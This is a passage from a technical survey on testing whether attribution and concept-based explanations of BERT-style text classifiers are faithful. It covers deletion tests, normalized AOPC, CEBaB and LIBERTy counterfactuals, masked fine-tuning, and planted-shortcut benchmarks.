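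To test the method, Vasileiou and Eberle fine-tuned BERT to count the nouns that two sentences share, so that only pairs of matching nouns should matter. BiLRP's scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct pairs. The Hessian method reached 0.62, less than the 0.67 from simply comparing token embeddings. The test did not include integrated Jacobians. The fine-tuned model's counts on new sentences had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts, so the model may not count exactly as intended, which makes the pairs treated as correct slightly uncertain.

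Vasileiou and Eberle also applied BiLRP to averaged token vectors from a BERT model that had not been fine-tuned for similarity. The largest positive contribution came from matching the [SEP] token in one sentence with [SEP] in the other. Every sentence contains this token, so the match gives no information about meaning. The pair mattered much less in SBERT, a version fine-tuned for similarity. SBERT's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.85, compared with 0.47 for the BERT model.

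On biomedical sentences, both models relied heavily on matching identical or closely related words, such as "leukemia" with "leukemia". Their predictions were fairly accurate for similar sentences and less accurate for dissimilar ones. Vasileiou and Eberle suggest that word matching is enough when two sentences agree but fails when they differ by something like a negation.

### Present in the model or used by it

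Concept-based methods examine a property, such as praise for the service, regardless of which words express it. The oldest of them is the probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. Palikhe and colleagues describe edge probing, which trains probes to predict grammatical and semantic labels, such as parts of speech and which expressions refer to the same thing. Probes did better with BERT's vectors than with embeddings that ignore context, and the improvement was larger for grammatical labels than for semantic ones.

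A model may not use the information that a probe finds. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, the first for praise of the food and the second for praise of the service, and the model's output is twice the first. A probe could detect praise of the service perfectly from the second coordinate, yet changing that coordinate would not change the output.

Concept activation vectors bring the output into the calculation. In TCAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, a linear classifier finds the direction v that separates texts with the concept from texts without it. The score for a class is

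score = g · v

where g is the gradient of the class output with respect to the internal vector. In the example, g is (2, 0). If v is (0, 1), the score is 0, which is correct because the model ignores service.

The right v is hard to find. Good food and good service often occur together in real reviews, so a classifier that detects praise of the service may rely on both coordinates and return v = (0.6, 0.8). The score is then 1.2, and service seems to matter. A related method, ConceptSHAP, uses Shapley values to divide the credit for a prediction among several concepts. It also starts from concept directions, so it can have the same error.

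Another approach is to remove the concept and see whether the output changes. For a direction v of length 1, the calculation is

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats this step with newly trained linear classifiers, each of which finds another direction that predicts the concept. LEACE, a later method, also removes the information about a concept that a linear classifier could use. If h is (2, 1) and v is correctly (0, 1), then h′ is (2, 0) and the output stays at 4. If v is incorrectly (0.6, 0.8), then h′ is (0.8, −0.6) and the output falls to 1.6, because the calculation also removes some of the praise for the food.

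CausaLM tries to avoid this by training a new version of the model that discards one concept while preserving a related one. This controls for concepts that occur together, but the new model may not work like the original. INLP and CausaLM estimate the effect of a review not mentioning the service, so neither is suited to estimating the effect of changing the service from good to bad.

### CEBaB: rewriting the review

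The direct way to find out whether a classifier uses a concept is to change the concept in the text and run the classifier again. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) paid workers to edit 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. The workers made the food, service, ambiance or noise level good, bad or unmentioned, and left everything else unchanged. Five workers then labelled every text for each of the four aspects and gave it one to five stars. The dataset contains 15,089 texts, and 99% of the edits got the label the editor intended.

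Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an older recurrent network to predict the ratings. The training set contained only one text from each group of edits, so the models couldn't learn the effects by comparing versions. Changing an aspect from negative to positive raised the ratings by the following number of stars:

| Aspect | Ratings by people | Predictions by BERT |
|---|---|---|
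| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Service had a larger effect on BERT's predictions (about 1.42) than on diners' ratings (0.98). A faithful explanation of BERT should therefore give the effect as about 1.42.

The main evaluation is done on individual reviews. The true effect of an edit is the vector of class probabilities for the edited text minus the vector for the original. The explanation method has to estimate this difference without using the edited text, and its error is the distance between the estimate and the true effect. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. Cosine distance depends only on the vectors' directions, the difference in length ignores direction, and Euclidean distance depends on both direction and length. If the true effect on two classes is (−0.3, 0.3) and the estimate is (0.3, −0.3), the difference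 in length is zero even though the estimate points in the opposite direction.

Their very simple baseline estimates the effect of changing the food in a review to bad. It picks another real review with bad food and the same labels for the other aspects, runs the classifier on it, and subtracts the classifier's prediction for the original review. On BERT, this baseline had the lowest error on all three distances, though INLP tied with it on cosine distance. A method that fits a simple regression to the concept labels also did well.

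This result reflects poorly on the more elaborate methods, though the comparison was not entirely even. The baseline receives the direction of the change and predicted labels for all four aspects. TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM receive neither, so they can't tell whether a change turns good food into bad food or only removes any mention of food. But users would often have this information, and being unable to use it is a real disadvantage.

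### What later tests changed

Several later methods improved on the original results. *MCCE* (2024) reports that the Causal Proxy Model beat existing approaches on CEBaB. The proxy is a second model that takes the original text plus a token naming the desired change, and predicts what the first model would output for the edited text. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) modifies the removal step of INLP and LEACE, which improved the direction but not the size of LEACE's estimates, and the size but not the direction of INLP's. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) edits the internal vector instead of the text, and its estimates of average effects on CEBaB agreed well with the reference values.

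*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) has a large language model write the edited review. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) report in *LIBERTy* that such edits did better on CEBaB than matching methods, which, like the simple baseline, look up a similar real text. They suspect that the benchmark partly explains this success, because people wrote CEBaB's reference texts by editing short reviews, a process that a language model can imitate closely.

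The LIBERTy benchmark uses a causal graph to specify how concepts such as education and work experience affect one another, and GPT-4o writes a text from the resulting values. To produce a changed version of a text, the software sets one concept to a new value, updates every concept that depends on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again with the same fictional author and template. The three datasets cover job applications, symptoms described in a medical forum, and interviews with nurses about workplace violence. The texts average more than 300 words.

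The results below are for DeBERTa-v3. Order is the share of comparisons in which the method correctly identifies which of two concept changes has the larger signed effect on a class probability. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, vectors from a fine-tuned encoder | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| Matching, predicted probabilities of the concepts | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Matching, predicted concept labels | 0.38 | 0.76 |
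| Matching, general sentence vectors | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Matching, vectors from pre-trained DeBERTa | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Concept removal with LEACE (medical texts only) | 0.62 | 0.42 |

Matching with a fine-tuned encoder did best by a wide margin. The encoder was trained on the same task as the DeBERTa model it helped to explain, so the two probably represent texts in similar ways. The error for GPT-4o, which had no such training, was 0.48. Toker and colleagues did not test the Causal Proxy Model.

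LIBERTy and CEBaB also define the effect of a concept differently. In LIBERTy's job applications, gender influences an applicant's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience, so changing the gender can also change the education in the new text. A classifier that ignored gender and relied on education would still show an effect of gender. This effect is useful for measuring a disparity between groups, but an employer couldn't tell from it whether the classifier responds to gender itself. CEBaB's edits leave the other aspects alone, so they come closer to measuring that response.

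### Features from sparse autoencoders

All the concept methods so far need someone to choose the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for its own. It is a small network that expands an internal vector h into a much longer list of feature activations a, then tries to reconstruct h from them:

a = max(0, W h + b)

ĥ = D a + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make ĥ close to h while keeping most activations at zero. Each vector becomes a sum of a few columns of D, ideally with one recognizable meaning per column. A researcher then names each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. These texts show when the feature is active but, as with probes, not what the model does with it.

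Attribution methods can score these features instead of tokens. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, which is a decoder, so the results may not carry over to BERT. The study used an autoencoder with 32,768 features at one layer, trained small classifiers to predict the sentiment of SST-2 sentences from those features, and explained the classifiers with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. To measure the features' real effects, it changed them inside GPT-2 and recorded how far the model's next-word prediction shifted between "wonderful" and "awful".

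For the nonlinear classifier, which used 116 features, the three methods ranked the features fairly similarly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28. None predicted the direction of the effects better than chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that they are faithful.

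However, the experiment doesn't show that SHAP explained the classifier badly, because the SHAP scores describe the added classifier while the measured effects come from GPT-2. SHAP could describe the classifier perfectly and still fail this test if GPT-2 used the features differently. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this setup because people study such features to understand the language model. The low correlations are therefore a warning about explaining a model through a probe trained on its features.

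They also edited sentences to change the sentiment at known places, then checked whether the scores could pick out the features whose activations had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP reached 0.79 when they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, but only 0.52 when they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence. They attribute the lower result to deletion spreading its effect over many features, so that the change in each is too small to detect.

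## Testing faithfulness by deleting tokens

We can't directly observe which words an encoder relied on, so most tests of faithfulness are indirect. If an explanation ranks the right words highest, deleting them should change the prediction a lot, while deleting the lowest-ranked words should change it little. Enguehard's comparison of integration paths and the tests of Contrast-CAT both used this idea.

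### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced the two usual versions of the test to language processing in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with average text lengths from 16 to 4,761 tokens. Let m be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text x, and let r be the words that an explanation selects. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

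sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that deleting the selected words weakens the prediction. Its sufficiency score should be low, despite the name, because a low score means that the selected words alone nearly reproduce the prediction.

In the housing association example, removing "portal" lowered the probability of "urgent" from 0.96 to 0.20, so an explanation that selects "portal" has a comprehensiveness of 0.76. Removing "leaking" and "baby" instead lowered it only to 0.95, so an explanation that selects those two words has a comprehensiveness of 0.01.

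The two measures can give conflicting results. If a review calls a film dull in two sentences, either sentence may be enough for the model to predict "negative". An explanation that selects only one of them has good sufficiency and poor comprehensiveness, because the other sentence still supports the prediction after the selected one is deleted.

DeYoung and colleagues presented the measures as a starting point and called the question of how best to measure faithfulness open.

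An attribution method scores every word, so the tester also has to decide how many words to delete. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that in ERASER this number depends on the dataset, so scores from different datasets cannot be compared. The remedy is to average the results over several cut-offs, which gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

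The choice of cut-offs also affects the score. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* deletes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, whereas *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) deletes 10% to 100% of the positively scored tokens in steps of 10%. Suppose only one word in a 100-word text affects the prediction, and deleting it lowers the probability by 0.7. One explanation ranks this word first and another ranks it fifteenth. With the first set of cut-offs, the explanations score 0.70 and 0.28. With the second set, if every token has a positive score, they score 0.70 and 0.63, so the second explanation's serious mistake barely lowers its score.

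Edin and colleagues delete one token at a time until none are left:

AOPC = (1/N) Σ_i [f(x) − f(x without the first i tokens)]

where N is the number of tokens and i runs from 1 to N. Deleting from the highest score downwards gives comprehensiveness, and deleting from the lowest score upwards gives sufficiency. The best possible sufficiency is therefore also the worst possible comprehensiveness.

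### How the model affects the score

A perfect explanation can still get a mediocre score. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models that each read four features, all equal to 1. One model spreads its weight fairly evenly, at 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. The other concentrates it, at 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1.0, and in a linear model with these inputs the weights are the correct attributions. Removing the features in the correct order lowers the outputs as follows:

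| Features removed | Spread-out model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (comprehensiveness) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Removing the least important features first gives a sufficiency of 0.50 for the spread-out model and 0.35 for the concentrated one. Both explanations are exactly right, and the concentrated model scores better on both measures only because it relies on fewer features.

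Interactions between features also change the highest comprehensiveness an explanation can reach. Edin and colleagues consider a model that adds 0.7 if either of two features is present and 0.3 if either of two others is. Its output doesn't fall until both features of a pair are removed, so no explanation can score above 0.60. If the model instead requires both features of each pair, removing one eliminates the pair's contribution, and the maximum is 0.925. The first case resembles a review that praises a film twice, where either compliment is enough to show approval, and the second resembles the phrase "not bad", which needs both words.

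These differences also appear in real models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared AOPC scores across models, often to claim that some kind of training makes a model easier to explain.

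### Normalized AOPC

The correction that Edin and colleagues propose places each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

This is the formula in their algorithm. The equation printed in their main text subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, evidently by mistake.

The limits are 0.50 and 0.75 for the spread-out model and 0.35 and 0.90 for the concentrated one, so a perfect explanation of either model now has a comprehensiveness of 1. Suppose an explanation of the concentrated model wrongly swaps the features with weights 0.1 and 0.2. Its raw score is 0.875, higher than the 0.75 of the perfect explanation of the spread-out model. After normalization, it scores 0.95, below the perfect explanation's 1.

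*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) uses a simpler correction, which divides comprehensiveness by the fall in probability after removing every token. This would not help here, because both linear models lose 1.0 when all their features are removed.

Finding the exact limits means checking every order of deletion. Twelve tokens already have 479 million orders, so Edin and colleagues use a beam search for longer texts. For the upper limit, the search works like this:

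1. Delete each token on its own and keep the B deletions that lower the output most.
2. Extend each of these by every remaining token, and keep the B partial orders with the largest total fall so far.
3. Repeat until every order includes all the tokens, then take the best one.

A second search finds the lower limit by keeping the smallest falls instead. The number of model calls grows as B·N², reaching about 50,000 for 100 tokens and a beam of five. A search of that size took around a minute with BERT on an Nvidia A100 processor, and a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes.

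A narrow beam can miss the true limit. In the "either" model, no single deletion has any effect, so a search that keeps only one order may start with the less important pair. It would then find an upper limit of 0.40 instead of 0.60. A beam of five was enough for most datasets, but models trained on the news dataset AG-News needed 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that these models contain many such interactions, but haven't confirmed it.

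They tested the correction with eight attribution methods on twelve models. The table gives Kendall correlations between the rankings before and after normalization, where 1 means the order didn't change.

| Dataset | Ranking of models: comprehensiveness | Ranking of models: sufficiency | Ranking of methods: comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
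| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalization mostly changes the ranking of the models and leaves the ranking of the methods nearly intact. Edin and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent across all the datasets, but for sufficiency on SNLI, only the ranking of the methods changed.

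The method rankings are stable largely because of the formula. For one model and one text, it shifts and scales every method's score by the same amounts, so the order can't change. The order can change only when scores are averaged over many texts, because each text has its own limits. Someone who only wants to compare methods on one model can therefore usually skip the compute-heavy search.

Even after normalization, models are not fully comparable, because the score that a random ranking would get still varies between them. Random rankings have an average normalized comprehensiveness of 0.50 for the two linear models, 0.33 for the "either" model and 0.67 for the "both" model. A normalized score of 0.6 would therefore be well above chance for the "either" model but below chance for the "both" model. This kind of difference could explain part of the gap that Edin and colleagues found between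 BERT and RoBERTa models trained on IMDB.

Interactions between features also cause problems for other tests. Sensitivity-n requires the scores of a group of features to add up to the change in output when all those features are removed. If a model outputs 1 when at least one of two features is present, removing both changes the output by 1, so their scores must add up to 1. But removing either one alone changes nothing, so each score must also be 0, and no explanation can meet both conditions.

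### Inputs unlike the training data

Deletion tests also assume that a model's output for a text with tokens deleted is informative about how it handles the original text. Models are ordinarily fine-tuned on unmasked text, but a deletion test may mask any share of the text, up to all of it, so most of the test's inputs are out-of-distribution.

Suppose a spam filter outputs "spam" for any text made up mostly of [MASK] tokens. Masking the real evidence in a spam message would then hardly lower the probability of "spam", so even a perfect explanation would look unfaithful. In a harmless message, masking almost any words would lower the probability of "not spam", so a random ranking would look good.

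Faithfulness is about the model, so the damaged texts don't need to make sense to people. But the model's response to them can be unreliable, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) show in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* by masking every token. Such an input contains no information except its length, so a model should predict the most frequent class. RoBERTa models with ordinary fine-tuning performed worse than this baseline.

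### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester masks the highest-scored tokens in all the training and test texts, trains a new model on the masked texts, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does after masking random tokens, the highest-scored tokens matter. Masked texts are no longer out-of-distribution for the new model because it was trained on them.

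This test can fail to recognize a correct explanation when tokens are redundant. If the original model relies on "superb" but most positive reviews also contain "excellent", the retrained model can learn to use "excellent" and remain accurate. A recursive version of ROAR from 2022 addresses this by masking a tenth of the tokens, retraining, computing new scores with the new model, and repeating until no tokens are left. Once the model relies on "excellent", that word should get a high score and be masked in a later round.

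Madsen, who also worked on the recursive version, and colleagues list three remaining problems. Repeated training takes a lot of compute. The test examines the retrained models, so it can't establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model in use. Retraining also leaks the correct label, because the scores are computed for that label. For example, if a review praises the acting and criticizes the plot, the masks cover the praise when its label is "positive" and the criticism when its label is "negative". The new model can learn to infer the label from the remaining text.

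### Soft erasure

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) addresses a different weakness. The usual tests depend only on which tokens an explanation selects, not on the sizes of their scores. For "not bad", occlusion and Shapley both rank "not" first, so they get the same comprehensiveness, even though occlusion gave "bad" a score of +0.3 and Shapley gave it −0.05.

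Their soft erasure randomly blanks out parts of each token's vector, by an amount that depends on the token's score. In soft comprehensiveness, a token with a score of 0.8 loses most of its vector and one with a score of 0.1 loses little. Soft sufficiency reverses this, so the high-scored token keeps most of its vector. Zhao and Aletras report that these measures ranked the more faithful explanations higher more consistently than the usual versions did. *Noiser* (2025) adds the two soft measures into a single faithfulness score for explanations of large language models.

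Soft erasure changes the input less abruptly, but it probably doesn't solve the out-of-distribution problem, since a vector with some of its numbers set to zero isn't the embedding of any real token.

It also makes the result depend on the overall level of the scores. Huang and Chan (2026) examine this in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. In the version they study, the sufficiency test keeps each token's vector with a probability equal to its score and otherwise replaces it with zeros. The expected number of tokens left is therefore the sum of the scores. The measure is

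soft sufficiency = max(0, D_0 − D) / D_0

where D is the distance between the model's output probabilities before and after the erasure, and D_0 is the same distance when every vector is zero. If D_0 is 0.8 and D is 0.2, soft sufficiency is 0.75. Higher is better here, unlike in ERASER's version.

A method that gives every token a high score leaves most of the text in place, so the output barely moves. Huang and Chan found this effect with the generative model Llama on IMDB reviews:

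| Source of the scores | Expected tokens left | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Grad-ELLM, their own method | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |

Random numbers came second because they left about four times as much text as most of the real methods.

To correct this, Huang and Chan raise each score to a power α, chosen so that the new scores average a target π. Suppose two tokens have scores of 0.64 and 0.04, which would keep 34% of the text on average. With α = 0.5 the scores become 0.8 and 0.2, which would keep 50%. The ranking of the tokens stays the same. They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the resulting curve.

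With equal amounts of text left, random numbers had the lowest average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral, another generative model. They still did surprisingly well on comprehensiveness, ranking first on SST-2 for one model and second for the other, ahead of integrated gradients and attention both times. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank tokens badly or the models need more context than the test leaves them.

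All of these experiments used decoders, so they don't show how the methods would rank on BERT. But the bias comes from how the test uses the scores, so it should affect soft erasure on encoders too.

Huang and Chan also distinguish two ways of running the model after tokens are deleted. In an ordinary run, the model recomputes its attention weights, so the change in output includes the effect of attention shifting to other tokens. The tester can instead fix these weights at their original values and measure only the effect of losing the token's own content. The choice matters for methods such as DecompX, which also treat attention weights as fixed.

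### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen and colleagues propose masked fine-tuning, which trains the model to handle masked text from the start. They leave half the texts in each training batch unchanged. For each of the others, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. The validation data, which determine when training stops, include a masked and an unmasked copy of each text.

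They fine-tuned RoBERTa this way on 16 classification datasets, with five random seeds each. Accuracy on ordinary text did not drop, but training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. Some runs of the larger RoBERTa failed to converge on two artificial question-answering tasks. When every token was masked, the models now did about as well as always guessing the most frequent class.

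Random masking in training doesn't guarantee that a model can handle the masks of a deletion test, which fall on particular words. Madsen and colleagues therefore check the internal vectors with a statistical method called MaSF:

1. Run the model on randomly masked validation texts. For every coordinate in every layer, record the largest value across the tokens of each text.
2. Run the model on a test text, masked according to an explanation, and find how extreme its values are compared with the recorded ones. This gives a p-value for each coordinate.
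3. Combine the p-values within each layer, then across layers, and finally across all the test texts.

A combined p-value below 0.05 indicates that some of the texts are out-of-distribution. The masked texts passed this check consistently only with masked fine-tuning, and even then a few datasets, such as one of the artificial tasks, failed when every token was masked. Madsen and colleagues attribute these failures to the small number of fully masked texts in the validation data. Passing doesn't prove that a text is in-distribution, because the check may miss a difference.

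The deletion test follows recursive ROAR without the retraining. It masks the top 10% of tokens, recomputes the scores on the masked text, masks another 10%, and so on. The result is the average gap between the model's performance after random masking and after masking by score. A gap of 12 means performance was on average 12 percentage points lower after masking by score than after random masking, and a negative gap means the explanation did worse than chance.

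Madsen and colleagues compared nine ways of scoring tokens. Several methods appear both with signed scores and with absolute values, which ignore whether a token supports or opposes the label. The table gives the gaps for the smaller RoBERTa on four datasets. BoolQ contains yes/no questions about a passage, and Anemia contains hospital notes.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | BoolQ | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
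| Gradient, L2 norm | 12.2 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 23.8 |
| Gradient times input, absolute | 7.1 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 16.6 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 20.0 |
| Occlusion, absolute | 16.6 | 11.8 | 5.3 | 18.9 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | 0.6 | −1.3 | 9.7 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 62.0 |
| Occlusion, signed | 51.6 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 63.3 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 40.5 | 21.2 | – |

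The ninth method takes the L1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates, and performed almost identically to the L2 norm. Beam search looks for the masking order that scores best on the deletion test. It was too slow for the four datasets with the longest texts.

Signed scores have an advantage in this test. If a positive review includes some criticism, a good signed method masks the praise first and leaves the criticism, so the model may switch to "negative". Performance can then fall below its level on fully masked text. Absolute scores can't distinguish praise from criticism, so it is fairer to compare methods only within each group.

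Among the signed methods, occlusion beat integrated gradients on 15 of the 16 datasets and was 0.1 points behind on the other. Beam search beat occlusion on nine of the twelve datasets where it was feasible. The results were much closer among the absolute methods, where a gradient-based method did at least as well as occlusion on at least half the datasets, including IMDB and Anemia. Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods based on masking are consistently the most faithful, but their figures support this only for signed scores.

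Signed gradient times input did worse than chance on seven datasets, while signed integrated gradients did well on most of them. Bastings and colleagues had found no difference between these two methods on BERT with the same baseline of zeros. The two studies used different models and tests, and their results don't explain the disagreement.

Occlusion benefits from masked fine-tuning because its scores come from the model's outputs for masked text. In an ordinary model those outputs are unreliable, so the scores are too. This explanation makes sense, but Madsen and colleagues did not test it directly. Doing so would require running the same deletion test on an ordinary model, where they argue the test isn't valid.

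Masked fine-tuning can't test a model that is already in use, so it only helps developers who plan for it. Occlusion, the method that did well, is also slow, taking 25 hours on an Nvidia V100 processor for the 25,000 IMDB test reviews, compared with 34 minutes for the gradient norm.

### The circularity objection

A comprehensiveness test first masks the token with the highest score and measures how far the output falls. Occlusion computes each token's score in the same way, so when the test removes one token at a time, no method can beat occlusion at the first step, whatever the model does internally. The test may therefore measure how closely a method resembles the test itself, an objection that Edin and colleagues also report.

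The problem is most obvious when the test compares an explanation with occlusion. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* includes such a measure, a rank correlation with the scores from leaving out one word at a time. Occlusion would score 1 by definition. Beam search explicitly optimizes the result of a deletion test, so its high scores mainly show that the search works.

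A method can also resemble the test in what it substitutes for missing words. Sarpong and Commey stress this choice for attribution methods, and deletion tests require it too. Edin and colleagues used [MASK] both in the test and as the reference for occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients. A method that used [PAD] instead could do worse in such a test simply because it measures the effect of a slightly different substitution.

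One reply, from Madsen and colleagues, is to define a token as important if masking it harms performance more than masking a random token. By that definition the test isn't circular, and occlusion and beam search are good methods because they measure the effect of masking. The definition is reasonable for a user who wants to know what would happen if certain words were missing. It is less convincing for someone who wants to know how the model used the words that were there, since the model's response to a gap may have little to do with how it processed the full text.

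However, a method doesn't have to resemble the test to do well on it. DecompX masks no tokens, yet it beat occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP in the deletion tests of Edin and colleagues. Its success is therefore better evidence of faithfulness than a similar score for occlusion would be. Signed occlusion beat integrated gradients in the experiments of Madsen and colleagues, but that result is harder to interpret, because either more reliable scores or resemblance to the test would produce it.

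## Testing faithfulness where the right answer is known

A good score on a deletion test can mean that an explanation is faithful, or only that the explanation method resembles the test. To avoid this ambiguity, a tester can plant a pattern in the training data, check that the model has learned to rely on it, and see which explanation methods find it.

### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues start from an ordinary dataset, such as the film reviews in SST-2, and add invented tokens that occur nowhere in it. They use three kinds of shortcut:

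- Single token: "#0" makes the label negative and "#1" makes it positive.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third invented token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are in the text, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two harder kinds imitate a shortcut that BERT classifiers learn from IMDB, which is to largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" is meaningful only with the words after it, and the order of the words matters too.

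Bastings and colleagues make each synthetic example by copying a random review, choosing a label at random and inserting the matching tokens at random positions. "A lifeless mess" might become "a #1 lifeless mess", labelled positive. The synthetic examples make the training set 20% larger, so about one in six training examples contains the shortcut. For the two-token shortcuts, they also insert one of the tokens into some ordinary reviews without changing the label, so the model has to learn the whole rule.

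Two checks establish that the model uses the shortcut. The first measures its accuracy on a test set in which every text contains the shortcut. BERT scored at least 99.7% in all nine combinations of the three shortcuts with three datasets (SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity). In the second check, a model trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, no better than guessing, so nothing else in the texts predicts the label. On ordinary texts, the models with planted shortcuts lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on average.

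In about half of the synthetic reviews, the sentiment of the text agrees with the planted label, so the model could use the sentiment as well as the shortcut. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test on texts where the shortcut always contradicts the original label, and got very similar results.

Sarpong and Commey consider the protocol important because, unlike the words that people highlight, it provides a known answer about what the model relies on.

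### What the methods found in BERT

The main measure is precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method ranks at the top. If the shortcut has two tokens and only one is in the method's top two, precision is 0.5. Each cell below lists results for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. Integrated gradients uses logits and 1,000 steps, and LIME uses 3,000 masked copies.

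| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| LIME, unknown-word token | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |
| LIME, [MASK] | 0.98 / 0.62 / 0.78 | 0.93 / 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.58 / 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients, [MASK] | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
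| Integrated gradients, [PAD] | 0.79 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.47 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.46 / 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, zeros | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 |

The L2 norm of the gradient, one of the simplest methods, performed best by a wide margin. Its lowest precision was 0.87, for the token in context on IMDB. The mean rank is how far down the list a reader must go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. Even in that case it was about 2, the best possible value for two tokens, so when the norm missed a token, it usually missed by one place.

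LIME's misses were much worse. For the same shortcut, its precision was 0.77, but the mean rank was 97. LIME usually ranked one of the two tokens near the top and often ranked the other far down. It also needs enough masked copies. With 100 instead of 3,000, its precision for the single token in the toxicity data fell from 1.00 to 0.67.

LIME mostly worked better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token rather than [MASK]. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning exposes BERT to the unknown-word token but not to [MASK].

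The choice of baseline input affected integrated gradients more than anything else. Averaged over the nine settings, precision was 0.66 with [MASK], 0.44 with zeros and 0.36 with [PAD]. [MASK] did at least as well as zeros in all nine settings and beat [PAD] in eight, which is consistent with Enguehard's results from deletion tests. With probabilities instead of logits, the average for [MASK] dropped below 0.5.

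### A token at the wrong end of the list

Gradient times input seems to score low mainly because of the sign of its attributions. With a single planted token on SST-2, it ranked that token first in 29% of the texts, but the mean rank was 17, so the average rank in the other 71% was between 23 and 24. SST-2 sentences are about that long, so the token was at or near the bottom. The same calculation for IMDB gives an average rank of about 257 for the misses, which is also close to the length of a typical review.

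Gradient times input therefore gave the planted token a score of large magnitude nearly every time, but the sign often marked the token as evidence against the label it had caused. The same may have happened with "eastwood". The mean of the gradient shows a similar pattern. The norm is never negative, so it cannot make this error, which probably explains much of its lead.

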